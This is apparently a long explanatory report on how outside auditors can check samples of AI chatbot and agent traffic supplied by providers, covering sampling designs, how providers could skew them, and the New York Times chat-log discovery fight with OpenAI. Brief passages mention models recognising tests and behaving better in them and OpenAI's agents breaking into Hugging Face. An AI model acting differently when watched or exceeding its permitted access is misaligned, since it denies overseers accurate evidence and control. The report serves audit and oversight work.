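# Verifying the samples of AI traffic that providers give to outside auditors

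## What is a traffic sample, and why must an outside auditor get it from the provider?

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents keep records of what people ask and what the systems answer. Courts, regulators, researchers and hired auditors want to see those records because they are the most direct evidence of how a system behaves in public use. An outsider cannot read them all, because a large service handles too many conversations and many are private. The outsider therefore works from a sample, which the company under audit usually prepares.

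In this report, the *provider* is the company that runs the AI system and holds the records of its use. *Traffic* means the requests sent to a deployed system and its responses, including the tool calls of agents (systems in which the model runs code, searches the web or edits files). A *record* is one logged unit of traffic, such as a conversation or an agent run. The *served population* is all the traffic the system handled in the audit period, logged or not. The *sampling frame* is the list of records from which the sample is drawn, and the *sample* is the set of records that reaches the auditor.

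A failure rate depends on whether the unit counted is an answer or a conversation. If each conversation holds ten answers and no conversation has more than one failure, a failure that occurs in 60 of every 100,000 answers affects 600 of every 100,000 conversations. Two parties can therefore honestly report rates that differ tenfold for the same traffic.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the auditor's job as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and checking its practices against relevant standards. It proposes a series of assurance levels, the lower of which rely more on what the company supplies. With traffic, the auditor mostly estimates a rate, such as how often the system gives harmful medical advice, or checks a stated policy, such as refusing to help minors with sexual role-play. Checking a policy often means estimating a rate too,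 since "it refuses" nearly always means "it refuses almost every time".

### Why test queries are not enough

An auditor with an ordinary account can show that a failure is possible by sending the system test questions, but can't show how often the failure happens to real users. If all conversations are sorted into kinds, the overall failure rate is the sum of s × h over all kinds, where s is a kind's share of traffic and h is the share of its conversations that go wrong. The auditor can estimate h with realistic tests, but those tests give no information about s, which depends on what millions of users type.

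*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, compared misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations with results on "challenging prompts", real prompts that earlier models had failed on. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the challenging prompts on violence and 6.7% of those on sexual content. In real use, violations were more common for sexual content (110.2 per 100,000 answers) than for violence (13.7 per 100,000). The model failed none of the challenging prompts on extremism, but its real violation rate was 4.6 per 100,000, more than five times the previous model's. High failure rates are expected on prompts chosen for their difficulty, but the wrong ordering is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to estimate real-world frequencies from a test.

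Models can also tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, and it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every traditional test suite, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Much of the recognition came from crude cues such as exam-style wording, so more careful tests should narrow this gap, but they would not reveal the shares s.

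*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that systems that adapt to a user over time can cause harm through long interaction, and that one-shot or simulated audits miss this harm.

Public conversations can partly substitute for a provider's traffic. Williams and colleagues fed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, to newer models and graded the new answers. The resulting estimates missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic, which is surprisingly good for old data. But only OpenAI had the real rates needed to calculate that 2.44, so an outsider who uses the same method on another company's model can't tell how far off the estimates are. OpenAI also produced all these figures itself, using its own automated graders.

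### Why the provider keeps control

Providers have legitimate reasons for not opening their logs. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' unreleased products, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. Privacy was OpenAI's main argument when news publishers demanded ChatGPT logs in court. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) lists privacy among the principal risks of outside access, along with exposing trade secrets and weakening a company's controls against misuse. It concludes that someone has to vet researchers and to limit and monitor what they see.

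Sharing a traffic sample can create a security risk. If the sample includes successful attempts to get round a system's safeguards, anyone who reads it can learn how to repeat them. The logs can also reveal a business customer's confidential instructions to the model and how heavily each product is used, which competitors would like to know.

These reasons for controlling access are real, and an auditor who dismisses them will make little progress, but the same control also lets a provider protect itself. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls the standoff between auditors and companies an unresolved tug-of-war. It notes that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report of the one outside investigation into the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

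### One conversation, six stages

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to come off a sedative, and the chatbot recommends a dangerously fast schedule. An auditor measuring harmful medical advice wants this conversation to be as likely to reach them as any other. It must first pass through six stages: being served, logged, retained, listed in the sampling frame, drawn for the sample, and redacted and handed over.

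At the *served* stage, the system answers the user. No traffic is missing yet, but a provider that knows which weeks the auditor will examine could run stricter filters during those weeks. Even if the provider does nothing to influence the sample, one week may not represent the year. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single ChatGPT model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions make that comparison less clear.

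Next, the provider's software *logs* the conversation by writing a record of it. A dropped connection can lose the final answer, which is the part that matters here. An agent's tool calls may go to a different log that nobody joins to the conversation. A provider can also deliberately switch logging off for a whole product, or agree to *zero data retention*, a contract term under which it does not store a customer's traffic. Customers have good reasons to ask for this term, but it leaves a gap in the evidence.

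The record must then be *retained* until the audit. Providers delete old records on a schedule, and a provider with something to hide could shorten the schedule for a troublesome feature. Users also delete records, and not at random. Someone ashamed of a conversation about sedatives has more reason to erase it than someone who asked for a soup recipe. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) describes the same pattern in surveys, where people leave out their income because it is high, so the missing values differ from the recorded ones.

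To be *listed in the frame*, the record has to fall within the provider's definition of what counts. A provider can openly exclude a lot of traffic at this stage. For their own study of about 1.3 million conversations, Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, software developers' API traffic, and the coding product Codex. They also excluded every conversation with a file attachment, because their software could not process them. If our user had attached a photograph of the pill bottle, the conversation would have been excluded. The OpenAI team disclosed these exclusions and said that its estimates best represent the traffic that remained. A less candid provider could choose its exclusions after looking at what each one would remove.

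Financial auditors have long known that sampling from the wrong population can mislead them. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator for company auditors, requires an auditor to make sure that the population suits the question, because sampling recorded items can't uncover omitted ones. To find sales that a company never recorded, the auditor should sample shipping documents instead. AI traffic has no equally obvious separate record that would reveal omissions, which is much of why it is hard to audit.

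Then somebody selects the records, and ours is either *drawn* or not. An engineer can bias the sample through carelessness, for example by taking the first 10,000 rows from a single server. A provider can also bias it deliberately by drawing several samples and handing over the one that looks best. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) point out in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that when the data holder draws the sample, nobody else sees the random draw. In their example, ten items in a set of 1,000 are bad. One fair draw of 100 items misses all ten with probability 0.35. A holder who secretly draws five times and keeps the best result has a 0.88 probability of getting a sample with no bad items. They add that even a fair draw reveals nothing about items that were never in the set.

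Last, the provider *redacts* the record and hands it over. An automatic privacy filter may remove the drug's name and dose as health data, leaving the reviewer with a polite conversation whose subject is unclear. A provider can also redact more than privacy requires, or report that it cannot find the record. Under a sensible PCAOB rule for such gaps, the auditor considers whether the conclusion would change if all the items that could not be examined were bad. If it would, the auditor looks for other evidence. The auditor also asks why the items were missing.

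### What a fair draw can show

If every record has the same chance of selection, a modest sample goes a long way. Let f be the share of records that are bad and m the number of random draws. One draw misses the bad records with probability 1 − f, all m draws miss them with probability (1 − f)^m, and so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

With f = 1%, 299 draws give a 95% chance of at least one bad record. The size of the population hardly enters into it, so the same 299 draws serve for a million conversations or a billion. (For small sets, Karamuk and colleagues give an exact version that does depend on size.)

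An auditor can also use the formula in reverse, to put an upper bound on the rate when a sample comes up clean. If the true rate were 0.1%, 3,000 random draws would all come up clean only about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds nothing in 3,000 draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the bound is 3 divided by the number of draws.

An auditor needs a large sample to find rare failures. OpenAI measured 4.6 failures per 100,000 answers for extremism, and at that rate an auditor needs roughly 65,000 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

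The reviewer also has to recognise a bad record when they see one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any trial that found no side effects how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a reviewer spots only half of the bad records, f in the formula effectively halves, and the probability that the 299 draws catch a 1% problem falls from 95% to 78%.

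### What happens when the draw is not fair

The results of both formulas depend on every record having an equal chance of selection. Australia's audit standard-setter, the AUASB, asks for less: only that every unit in the population have *some* chance of selection. The six stages can leave a bad record with no chance at all, which fails even the AUASB's condition.

Suppose that a bad record has only w times the chance of an ordinary one of reaching the auditor. The share of bad records in the auditor's hands is then no longer f but

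wf / (wf + 1 − f).

If f = 1% and w = 0.1, the auditor is in effect drawing from a population with 0.1% bad records. The 299 draws then have a 26% chance of including a bad record. A sample of 3,000 will contain none about one time in twenty, and an auditor who gets such a sample will report that the rate is below 0.1% when it is actually 1%. If w = 0, no sample of any size will contain a bad record.

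The value of w can become small without anyone cheating. After the system answers, the record has to pass through five more stages. Suppose bad records get through each stage at 80% of the ordinary rate, a difference that wouldn't look suspicious to an investigator at any single stage. Then w is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and a true rate of 1% looks like about 0.33%.

Basiri and Brunsdon give an everyday example of a false zero. A database of insurance claims shows no burglaries for uninsured households. Some of those homes were not burgled, while others were burgled but had no insurer to claim from. An analyst who assumes that every zero means no burglary will underestimate how well burglar alarms work, because the database contains so many unprotected homes that appear never to be burgled.

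Asking for more data helps much less than one would expect. Basiri and Brunsdon give a formula for the *effective sample size* of a large but skewed collection, meaning the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. It is roughly r / (1 − r) × 1/ρ², where r is the share of the population that the collection covers and ρ is the correlation between being in the collection and having the property of interest. Suppose a provider hands over half of 100 million conversations, 1% of all conversations are bad, and the bad ones had a 45% chance of inclusion against about 50% for the rest. The correlation is then about −0.01, and those 50 million records give about as accurate an estimate of the rate of bad conversations as 10,000 random ones would.

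## Which sampling designs can a provider use, and what can each one show?

A *sampling design* is the rule that decides which records in the frame enter the sample. It gives each record an *inclusion probability*, the chance that the record is selected. A design may deliberately give some records a higher probability than others, and an auditor can correct for this only if they know the probabilities.

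### Equal chances for every record

In *simple random sampling*, the provider numbers the N records in the frame and a random number generator picks n of them. Each record has the same chance of being picked, n/N, and the share of bad records in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the frame. The design works well for measuring common features, such as the share of conversations about health, but badly for rare failures and small groups of users, because the sample contains so few of them. If 2% of records are in Thai, a sample of 10,000 contains only about 200 Thai records. The provider can still bias the result by redrawing until it gets a sample it likes, or by changing which records are in the frame.

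The statistician William Cochran gave the usual formula for the size of such a sample:

n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the rate the auditor expects, e is the margin of error they will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. An auditor with no idea of p uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample size. A margin of one percentage point then requires 9,604 records. For a small frame, the auditor divides n by 1 + (n − 1)/N, which makes almost no difference when N is in the millions. eDiscovery Today reported that OpenAI has cited a judge's use of the formula to support its own proposals for sampling chat logs.

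The one-point margin from a sample of 9,604 is too wide to be useful for a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations. To measure that rate to within 0.02 points, the auditor needs about 96,000 records. The formula also applies only to simple random samples, so a provider can't use it to defend the size of a sample drawn another way.

*Systematic sampling* takes every k-th record after a random starting point, so each record has a 1/k chance of selection. If the provider sorts records by time, the sample spreads evenly over the audit period, which is useful when behaviour drifts. The sample can be unrepresentative if the traffic repeats in a cycle whose length divides evenly into k. Suppose a business customer's software sends requests in a repeating cycle of ten steps, and the provider sorts its records by customer. With k = 1,000, every record sampled from that customer will come from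 the same step. The auditor also can't calculate a margin of error from one systematic sample without assuming that the records are in effectively random order. And because there are only k possible samples, an engineer could run an automatic grader over all 1,000 and claim that the starting point of the best-scoring sample was chosen at random.

*Hash-threshold selection* suits a service that runs on thousands of servers. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Each server hashes a record's identifier together with a fixed value called the seed, and keeps the record if the result falls in, say, the lowest 0.1% of possible values. Each record then has a 0.1% chance of selection, and the sample can be used for the same estimates as a simple random sample. The sample size varies slightly, so 10 million records yield about 10,000,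 give or take 200.

An auditor can recompute the hash of every record they receive and spot any that don't belong in the sample, but this won't reveal selected records that the provider held back. The provider can also manipulate the selection itself. If it picks the seed after seeing the records, it can try many seeds until one leaves out the records it wants to hide. If it knows the seed before it assigns identifiers, it can give such a record an identifier whose hash falls outside the selected range. Neither method works if the seed comes from a public source after the provider has fixed the identifiers.

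*Reservoir sampling* draws a fixed number of records from a live stream whose final length nobody knows yet. The first n records fill the reservoir. When record number t arrives, the software admits it with probability n/t and, if it gets in, throws out one of the n existing records at random. A record already in the reservoir survives that step with probability 1 − (n/t)(1/n), which is (t − 1)/t. Multiplying a record's chance of entry by its chance of surviving each later step gives

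n/t × t/(t + 1) × (t + 1)/(t + 2) × … × (N − 1)/N = n/N

and so early and late records end up with the same chance. The provider gets the equivalent of a simple random sample without storing the whole stream. But nobody can repeat the draw afterwards, because the rejected records may no longer exist. The provider could also choose when to stop, having watched what was in the reservoir. A less deliberate error arises if each of 50 servers keeps its own 200 records and an engineer pools them without weights, since traffic from quiet servers then counts for too much.

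### Unequal chances and how to weight them

An auditor who cares about the Thai conversations would want more than 200 of them. In *stratified sampling*, the provider splits the frame into groups, such as products, regions or languages, and draws separately from each one. A record's chance of selection is the number drawn from its group divided by the group's size. Suppose the frame holds 9.8 million English records and 200,000 Thai ones, and the provider draws 5,000 of each. Reviewers find 10 harmful answers among the English records and 100 among the Thai ones. The unweighted average harm rate is 1.1%, which is far too high for the whole frame because Thai records make up half the sample but only 2% of the frame.

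The auditor corrects this by counting each record by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Let yᵢ be 1 if record i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let πᵢ be the record's inclusion probability. The estimated rate is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the sample. Each English record stands for 1,960 records in the frame and each Thai record for 40, so the estimate is (10 × 1,960 + 100 × 40) / 10 million, or about 0.24%. This estimator, which statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson, is right on average because a record with inclusion probability π appears in a fraction π of all the samples the design could produce, and counts 1/π times when it appears.

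The provider can also manipulate the weights. If it reports half the true number of Thai records, it halves the weight of every harmful Thai conversation without changing the sample. It could get a similar effect by classing mixed-language conversations as English.

For harm that builds up over weeks, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, the auditor needs each user's full history. *Cluster sampling* by account supplies it, because the provider draws accounts at random and hands over every conversation from each. If the provider draws *a* of *A* accounts, every conversation has an *a*/*A* chance of being included. The auditor loses precision because one person's conversations tend to be alike. Compared with drawing the same number of conversations individually, the variance is larger by a factor of about 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of conversations per account and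 ρ is the correlation between conversations from the same account. With *b* = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so 10,000 conversations from 500 accounts give an estimate about as precise as 2,100 drawn individually.

Providers often cap the number of records per account so that heavy users don't dominate, which changes what the sample measures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used two samples from the same group of about 130,000 users. One contained 1.58 million messages, with each user represented in proportion to how much they wrote. The other took at most six messages per user. A cap like that includes one in a thousand messages from someone who sent 6,000, but every message from someone who sent six. Without weights, the capped sample describes the typical user and the uncapped one describes the typical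 message. A provider could pick whichever looked better, and it also decides whether several accounts held by one person count as one.

### A classifier that decides which records to sample

*Two-phase sampling* is the most useful design for rare harms, and also the easiest to get wrong. The provider first runs an automatic classifier over the frame. It then draws the flagged records at a high rate and the unflagged ones at a low rate. (If the classifier ran on only a random tenth of the frame, every inclusion probability would be a tenth as large.)

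For example, a frame might contain 10 million conversations, of which 30,000 (0.3%) are harmful. The classifier flags 100,000 conversations (1%), including 20,000 of the harmful ones. The provider samples 5,000 flagged and 9,900 unflagged conversations, so the auditor weights each flagged conversation by 20 and each unflagged one by 1,000.

Now suppose the provider lowers the flagging threshold before the draw without telling the auditor, so the classifier flags 2% of traffic. Most of the newly flagged conversations are harmless. The provider still delivers 5,000 flagged and 9,900 unflagged records, and the auditor still uses the old weights.

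| | Threshold as declared | After the hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 100,000 (20,000 harmful) | 200,000 (22,000 harmful) |
| Unflagged conversations | 9.9 million (10,000 harmful) | 9.8 million (8,000 harmful) |
| Harmful among the 5,000 flagged in the sample | about 1,000 | about 550 |
| Harmful among the 9,900 unflagged in the sample | about 10 | about 8 |
| Auditor's estimate, with weights 20 and 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.19% |

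The estimated rate of harm falls by more than a third, although the system behaves exactly as before. The provider looks better because it flags more, which an outsider might take for diligence. Raising the threshold would have the opposite effect. The change could be innocent, since a safety team might adjust the threshold in the middle of a month without knowing that anyone was sampling.

The auditor could correct the estimate with the true counts. Each flagged record now represents 40 conversations and each unflagged record about 990, and these weights bring the estimate back to 0.30%. The auditor should therefore ask for daily counts of flagged and unflagged traffic, and for the classifier's score on every sampled record. In this example, about half of the flagged sample would have scores below the declared threshold.

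Even with correct weights, the design estimates the overall rate less precisely than its number of harmful conversations suggests. The sample contains about 1,010 of them, compared with about 45 in a simple random sample of the same size, which makes it much more useful for studying how the harm happens. But its estimate of the overall rate is only about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 29,000 records, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ten or so harmful records in the unflagged part. Each of those ten represents 1,000 conversations, so a provider that left out five of them without disclosing it would cut the estimate from 0.30% to 0.25%.

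Grading errors get the same weight. If a grader wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, it adds about ten false cases to the unflagged sample, and the estimate rises from 0.30% to 0.40%. Automated graders do make this kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that if they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit option to answer that nothing is notable.

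### Keyword filters

In *keyword-filtered selection*, the provider searches the frame for a list of terms and draws only from the matches. This works for a narrow question, such as how the system answers people who name a particular sedative. It can't give an overall rate of harm, because conversations in which someone misspells the drug, uses its street name or writes in another language have an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for their absence. The provider can also bias the sample through its choice of terms, since a list of clinical names will probably bring in more careful conversations than a list of slang. The auditor can fix most of this by asking for a random sample of the records that didn't match, which turns the filter into a crude two-phase design.

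With any of these designs, the auditor depends on the provider for the facts needed to work out the inclusion probabilities.

| Design | Inclusion probability | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | n/N | Definition of the frame, N, n, random number generator and seed |
| Systematic | 1/k | k, starting point, sort order |
| Hash-threshold | Share of the hash range that counts as selected | Hash function, field hashed, seed, threshold |
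| Reservoir | n/N | Start and stop times, N, restarts, method of pooling servers |
| Stratified | Number drawn from the group ÷ size of the group | Definition and size of each group, number drawn from each |
| Clustered by account | a/A, and lower for heavy users under a cap | What counts as an account, a, A, any cap, each sampled account's total |
| Two-phase | Sampling rate for flagged or for unflagged records | Classifier version and threshold by date, counts of flagged and unflagged records, scores |
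| Keyword-filtered | Sampling rate among matches, and zero for everything else | Full list of terms, fields searched, number of matches and non-matches |

### Traffic outside the frame

All these probabilities apply only to records in the sampling frame, and providers commonly exclude deleted and temporary chats, enterprise accounts, and users who opted out of model training from it. Enterprise contracts often restrict how the provider may use a customer's data, and a provider may treat an opt-out from training as an opt-out from research too. The provider may still hold some of the excluded records, and an auditor could negotiate for a count of them or a separate sample under tighter rules.

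Zero data retention leaves a gap that is harder to fill, because neither a better sampling design nor a court order can recover conversations the provider did not keep. The provider should at least be able to report how much traffic is missing, since it has to meter use by customers with zero data retention to bill them.

How much does an excluded share matter? Let g be the share of traffic outside the frame and p the rate of harm inside it. If the auditor assumes nothing about the excluded traffic, it could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful, and the overall rate lies somewhere between

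(1 − g)p and (1 − g)p + g

These worst-case bounds differ by g, the share of traffic excluded, however large the sample. If the measured rate p is 0.3% and a fifth of traffic is excluded, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 20.24%. Even if only 1% is excluded, the upper bound is about 1.3%, more than four times the measured rate.

These bounds allow for every temporary chat being harmful, which is implausible, so they are too pessimistic to use as a forecast. An auditor can narrow them by assuming that excluded traffic is at most r times as harmful as the rest, which lowers the upper bound to p(1 + g(r − 1)). With r = 5 and a fifth of traffic excluded, the upper bound is 0.54%. But r is a guess unless the provider can support it, for instance with tallies from a classifier that runs on live traffic and stores no text.

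I think the more useful calculation works backwards from the claim under audit.

Suppose the provider claims that fewer than 0.5% of all conversations are harmful. If the rate is p = 0.3% in the traffic it sampled from, and a fifth of all traffic was excluded, the claim is false only if at least 1.3% of the excluded conversations are harmful. Readers can then judge whether a rate that high is plausible for temporary chats or enterprise customers.

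### Two providers' studies of their own traffic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies both illustrate these choices, though neither was meant as an audit. The main sample in OpenAI's study (Chatterji and colleagues) has one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, dated May 15, 2024 to June 26, 2025. (Elsewhere the paper gives July 2025 as the end.) It covers only the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro). It excludes users who had opted out of training, gave their age as under 18 or weren't logged in, as well as deleted conversations and deactivated or banned accounts. Leaving out banned accounts does little harm in a study of how people use a chatbot at work, but it would be a serious flaw in an audit of misuse, since many of those users were banned for breaking the rules.

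The team drew its sample from a table that was already a sample, taken at rates that changed over time. It used weights to make each day count in proportion to its total messages, but weighting by day doesn't correct for conversation length. When a design takes one message per conversation, a message in a 50-message conversation is one-fiftieth as likely to be chosen as a message that is the only one in its conversation. An auditor looking for failures in long conversations would also need to weight by conversation length.

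The exclusions also affect the study's main numbers. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 73% of the 2,627 million messages sent each day in June 2025 were unrelated to work. The total is an exact count for all consumer plans, including users who had opted out of training, but the 73% comes from the restricted sample. They describe logged-out users as a minority and give no figure for the other exclusions. If the excluded traffic made up 20% of messages, the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 78%. That range is still useful to an economist, because most messages would be unrelated to work even at the low end, whereas the same 20% made the bounds on a rare harm almost useless.

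Outsiders can check some of the labelling. The team published most of its classifier prompts, compared the classifiers with human judgements on WildChat conversations, and released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. But outsiders can't draw the sample again or read the sampled messages, which even the researchers never saw. They also can't easily reconcile the sample sizes, because OpenAI's announcement mentions 1.5 million conversations, which may refer to the separate sample of 1.58 million messages.

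Anthropic (2026) changed its sampling for the June edition of the Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use Claude. Earlier editions used seven-day samples. The March edition's sample covered February 5 to 12 and contained a million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026). The June edition instead samples a portion of each day's conversations. It covers chat, the agent products Cowork and Claude Code, and API traffic sent directly to Anthropic, but not traffic from customers who use Claude through another company's cloud. The main text gives no total sample size or exact dates.

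The daily data show that the mix of traffic in a sample can depend heavily on the dates it covers. Personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A February sample would have missed that surge, so a provider that chooses the audit week can influence the mix of traffic that auditors see.

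Outsiders can recheck some of Anthropic's calculations, but they can't check whether Claude sorted and interpreted the conversations correctly. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), a public dataset, includes figures for clusters, which are groups of similar conversations, and researchers can use these figures to recalculate shares. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions and had Claude answer them for about 250,000 conversations per research group. They too received only clusters and tallies, and the pilot included no Team, Enterprise or API data.

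Anthropic's software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, which protects privacy but can also remove a rare failure. Staff then reviewed the answers to open-ended questions and redacted or removed more clusters. Of the clusters describing misuse, they redacted only those that explained how users had got round Claude's safeguards. In Stanford's case, the redacted and removed clusters accounted for 4.28% of conversations, about 14 times the harmful share in the worked example above.

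## What happened when courts ordered AI companies to hand over chat logs?

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. The Daily News, the Intercept and other publishers brought similar cases, which a federal court in Manhattan now handles together as *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The two sides dispute how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles nearly word for word, which both call *regurgitation*. In January 2024 OpenAI called it "a rare bug". OpenAI holds the records needed to measure how often it happens.

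The publishers' lawyers therefore wanted much the same thing an auditor would want, but they had a judge who could order OpenAI to provide it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein presides over the case and hears objections to her orders.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

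OpenAI states in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times’ first demand, in May 2025, was for 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), later asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected partly on cost, arguing that the engineering work grows in proportion to the number of records, and proposed 20 million. The publishers accepted 20 million as a first step but reserved the right to ask for more.

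Wang's *Order* of November 7, 2025 describes the sample as "retained, anonymized consumer ChatGPT output logs". The sample therefore leaves out chats that users deleted, Temporary Chats that OpenAI discarded, and all logs from business customers and developers who use OpenAI's API. The publishers could not easily have filled these gaps, because by their account OpenAI had destroyed virtually all its API logs and said it did not control the logs of enterprise customers.

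The two sides spent more than eight months working out a sample meant to represent ChatGPT's output over the two years. News Plaintiffs say they designated the logs under an agreed protocol. OpenAI then had to fetch them from offline storage, decompress them and remove personal details. Because the parties had settled which logs to include before OpenAI delivered any, replacing one would depart from the protocol. But OpenAI carried out every step after the selection. The publishers say there are tens of billions of archived consumer chats. If there were 20 billion, each had on average a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection.

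A sample of 20 million conversations was almost certainly large enough to estimate a rate. OpenAI (2025) argued in November that more than 99.99% of the sampled conversations were irrelevant to the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe copyright. It added that the publishers conceded this, but according to Wang's order of December 2, they never did. If only 0.01% of conversations were relevant, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 of them, and an auditor could estimate the rate to within about 4% of its value. A sample of 120 million would narrow that to about 2%.

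The publishers had another reason to want more records. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they assert rights in 10.8 million works, so two thousand relevant conversations could show copying of only a tiny fraction of them. Unlike a plaintiff, who may want an example for each article, an auditor can usually manage with a good estimate of the rate.

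### OpenAI's proposal to hand over only the matches

In October 2025 the parties disputed whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) proposed to search it for *n-grams* (runs of consecutive words) that also appeared in the publishers' articles, and to produce only the conversations that matched. Soni (2025), in *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, reported that the company had offered targeted searches and broad classifications of how people used ChatGPT, and that the publishers had rejected both.

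The privacy case for this proposal is strong, because nearly all the people in the sample had nothing to do with the lawsuit and a good search would have kept their conversations inside OpenAI. But the search would also have turned a random sample into a keyword-filtered one, with the problems described in the last section. An n-gram search finds long copied passages but misses close paraphrases. The results also depend on how many consecutive words count as a match, and on whether the company searches before or after it removes names and web addresses.

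OpenAI could have added a random sample of the unmatched conversations to check what the search missed, but the sample would have had to be large because copied news is so rare. Suppose the publishers had received 100,000 unmatched conversations and found no copied news. They could then have said with 95% confidence that the search missed fewer than 3 per 100,000. There could still be about 600 missed conversations in the full 20 million, which is a lot if the search found only 2,000.

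Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample by November 14, or within seven days of finishing the removal of personal details. OpenAI asked her to reconsider and filed an objection with Stein. In a reply letter, the publishers called OpenAI's privacy argument a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

On December 2, Wang refused to reconsider. She pointed out in a footnote that OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million logs. In her view, OpenAI had either intended to produce them and changed its mind, or never intended to and de-identified them as a tactic or for some unexplained reason. OpenAI (2025) told Stein that Wang had minimised privacy concerns she accepted as sincere, and that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

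Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), he found that she had given enough weight to privacy. He considered the privacy interest weaker than in the wiretap case OpenAI had relied on, because users had chosen to give their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Ars Technica reported that, by OpenAI's account, the publishers could search the data but not copy or print anything irrelevant to the case.

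### What the publishers allege

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. Their motion gives only their side, and the public version redacts much of the testimony it relies on, so readers often can't see the evidence cited for an accusation.

The broadest allegation concerns the *retained* stage. The publishers say that on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed consumer logs, making tens of billions of them unsearchable. They also say it destroyed billions of conversations that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all logs it would otherwise delete, but the publishers allege that it kept deleting. They summarise the testimony of OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, as an admission that the company considered complying, decided it would be hard,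 and took no steps, but his answer is almost entirely redacted.

Some of the alleged deletions affected the sample directly. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations, or 5% of the sample, because it had deleted the originals before delivery. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. In their motion, the publishers round this second group up to another 5% and claim that OpenAI inserted over two million logs "of its own choosing". But 731,402 is only 3.7% of the 20 million conversations in the sample. If the 5% figure for the first group is right, the total is about 1.7 million, or just under 9%.

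Replacing 9% of a sample would hardly matter if the lost conversations were typical and their substitutes were random. The publishers allege that the lost conversations were not typical, and that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question. Those conversations are especially important to the case because ChatGPT may have used the publishers' current articles in them.

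For example, suppose 10% of the selected conversations used web search, and all 731,402 affected by the processing error were among them. If OpenAI replaced those with random conversations, the share using search would fall from 10% to 6.7%. Changing less than 4% of the sample would remove a third of the conversations that mattered most. This could happen unintentionally, because a record with several fetched pages is longer and more complicated than an ordinary chat, so processing software may well fail on it more often. The publishers' expert calculated the actual effect, but the figures are redacted.

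The alleged defect at the *redacted and handed over* stage was excessive redaction, which was easy to see. OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025 with about 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. An AI tool made them, and OpenAI added further layers of redaction. At a hearing on January 15, Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version a week later, but the publishers say that many of their names and web addresses were still missing.

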